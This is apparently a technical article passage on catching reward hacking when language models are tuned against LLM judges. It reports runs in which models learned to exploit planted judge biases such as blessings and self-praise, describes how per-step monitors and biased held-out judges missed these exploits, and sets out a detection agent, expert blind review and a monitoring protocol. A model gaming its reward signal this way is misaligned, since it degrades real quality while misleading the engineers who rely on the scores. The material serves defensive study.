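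Researchers tuned a 4-billion-parameter model with four biases on each of two tasks, and six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking. On health questions, the model began exploiting blessings around step 68 but self-praise only around step 460. Early in training, blessings were about as common in good answers as in bad ones, while self-praise was more common in bad ones, so training towards good answers held self-praise back for a while. This suggests that the earliest exploits may be features that also appear in good answers, which makes them easy to mistake for progress.

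Wang and colleagues then built a detection agent that is given the training logs but not the planted bias. It compares early outputs with late ones, proposes what has changed, measures the proposed change with code, and narrows down the step at which it began. In five of the six runs, the agent's best version came within 16 steps of the reference. In the sixth, where the model learned a difficult format gradually, that version was 82 steps late. Claude Code, a general programming assistant, made larger errors overall. Simpler monitors that checked each step separately missed three of the six runs, presumably because one blessing at the end of an answer doesn't look suspicious.

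Real judges have many biases at once, and the researchers tested the agent on only one at a time. All six runs in this comparison contained hacking, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The agent only reports a problem, and the engineer still has to fix the reward.

### Held-out judges

In ordinary training runs, the usual check for reward hacking is a judge that plays no part in training. This check is less useful the more it shares the training judge's mistakes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes this point about human approval. If approval is both the training signal and the test, the test will tend to miss the same errors as the training signal.

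Suppose the training reward has risen, and an engineer considers a real improvement and an exploit equally likely. If a held-out judge that approves all real improvements and 10% of exploits approves the new model, the probability of a real improvement rises from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.1), or 91%. If the held-out judge shares most of the training judge's biases and approves 80% of exploits, the probability rises only to 56%. Adding more judges with the same biases doesn't help much, because they would approve the same bad texts.

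In one CHERRL run, the model's score on a test of following precise instructions fell from 31.7 to 23.7 after tuning with the self-praise bias. But its score on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, rose slightly from 10.3 to 10.5, while tuning without the bias lowered it to 8.5. The researchers suspect that the Arena-Hard judge also rewards some of the exploits. The score on WritingBench, which a model also grades, did fall, so using more than one judge can help detect reward hacking.

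Judges from other model families are a sensible choice because they're less likely to have exactly the same biases. They may still share some biases from learning from similar texts, so engineers should test them. An engineer could add a paragraph of self-praise or padding to each of 100 ordinary outputs and see whether the held-out judge's scores rise. If they do, that judge can't be trusted to detect this exploit.

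Even an unbiased judge can miss repetition if it sees answers to only one prompt at a time. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that one tuned model got high ratings from a held-out judge although 94% of its outputs had the same opening line.

### Blind reading by experts

Experts can notice faults that nobody thought to measure. To prevent bias, they shouldn't know which model wrote a text, and they shouldn't have helped write the rubric or label the training data. They also need enough time to check claims. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators had three minutes per question and often accepted false arguments.

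Reading texts in pairs shows which model writes better answers, but it can hide repetition across answers, as a judge's ratings can. A reply that starts with "Okay" may well win its comparison even if the model starts most replies that way. Experts should therefore also read about 20 outputs to different prompts in one sitting and write down whatever recurs.

The main limit is the number of comparisons. In the study of rubrics learned from expert texts, the researchers preferred the tuned model's paper sections by 16 to 2. If they would prefer the tuned version with probability p in each comparison, the probability of at least 16 wins out of 18 is

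153 · p¹⁶ · (1 − p)² + 18 · p¹⁷ · (1 − p) + p¹⁸

The probability of 16 or more wins in 18 comparisons reaches 2.5% at p = 0.653, so a lower preference rate would rarely produce so many wins. The same calculation for 16 wins or fewer gives an upper limit of 0.986. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 65% to 99%, which is too wide to show whether these raters would prefer the tuned model two times out of three or nearly always. The interval also accounts only for random variation. If the raters were biased because they recognised the tuned model's style, even 1,800 comparisons would not remove that bias.

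Smaller preferences take many more comparisons to detect. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level.

| True preference for the tuned model | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

These numbers are correct only if the comparisons are independent, but judgements by the same expert tend to be alike. If five experts each make 40 comparisons, and two judgements by one expert have a correlation of 0.05, the 200 comparisons carry about as much information as 68 independent ones. With 20 experts making 10 comparisons each, the equivalent is about 138. Adding experts is therefore better than asking each one for more comparisons.

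### An evaluation protocol

For a medium-sized project, an engineer could combine these checks as follows. The exact numbers are judgement calls.

1. **Hold out prompts, a judge and experts.** Before training, set aside 300 prompts for monitoring and another 200 for the final test. Choose a judge from a different model family, give it instructions that don't repeat the training rubric, and test it with planted padding and self-praise. Recruit 20 experts who have no other role in the project.
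2. **Check every 20 steps.** Save the model and have the held-out judge grade its answers to the monitoring prompts. Record the training reward, the average length and the share of answers with the most common opening. If the reward is a rubric, add Scale AI's exploitation rate or its cheaper log-probability check. At every fifth check, someone should read 20 outputs together.
3. **Stop when the scores diverge.** Average the held-out score over the last three checks, because a single high score is often luck. If this average is clearly below its earlier best while the training reward is still rising, stop and return to the best checkpoint. If a reader finds an exploit that is spreading, stop even if every score is rising, and fix the reward before continuing.
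4. **Run one blind test.** On the 200 unused prompts, have each expert compare 10 pairs of answers from the base model and the chosen checkpoint, in random order. At $7.50 per comparison, the rate that Chakrabarty and colleagues paid for judgements of quality, this costs $1,500. If the experts had no preference and their judgements were independent, the tuned model would win 115 or more of the 200 comparisons only about 2% of the time. Experts who judge alike make such a result somewhat more likely, so a score just above 115 calls for more experts.
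5. **Don't repeat the test until it succeeds.** If an engineer tests five checkpoints that are no better than the base model, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, at least one will appear better about 23% of the time. After a failed test, the next version needs new prompts, and the engineer should report both results.
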